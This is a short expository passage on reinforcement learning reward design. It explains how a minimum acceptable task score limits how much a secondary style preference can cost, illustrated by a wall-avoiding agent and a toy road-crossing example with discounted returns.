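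The designer can also, in effect, constrain the task instead of the style by setting the lowest acceptable task score. The software reduces the weight on style towards zero as the agent's score falls to this minimum, and raises it when the score recovers. The agent began with a score of 150. When the minimum was also 150, it stayed close to the walls because it could not give up any reward without falling below the minimum. As the researchers lowered the minimum to 110, the agent moved farther away.

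If a calm road-crossing agent had to earn a return of at least 9.2 on the empty road, it could pause needlessly for two steps, which gives a return of 9.23, but not for three, which gives 9.14. The designer would then know how much delay the preference can cause. The minimum doesn't ensure that the agent will learn the two-step pause, because a plain stay bonus still makes it either cross at once or never leave.
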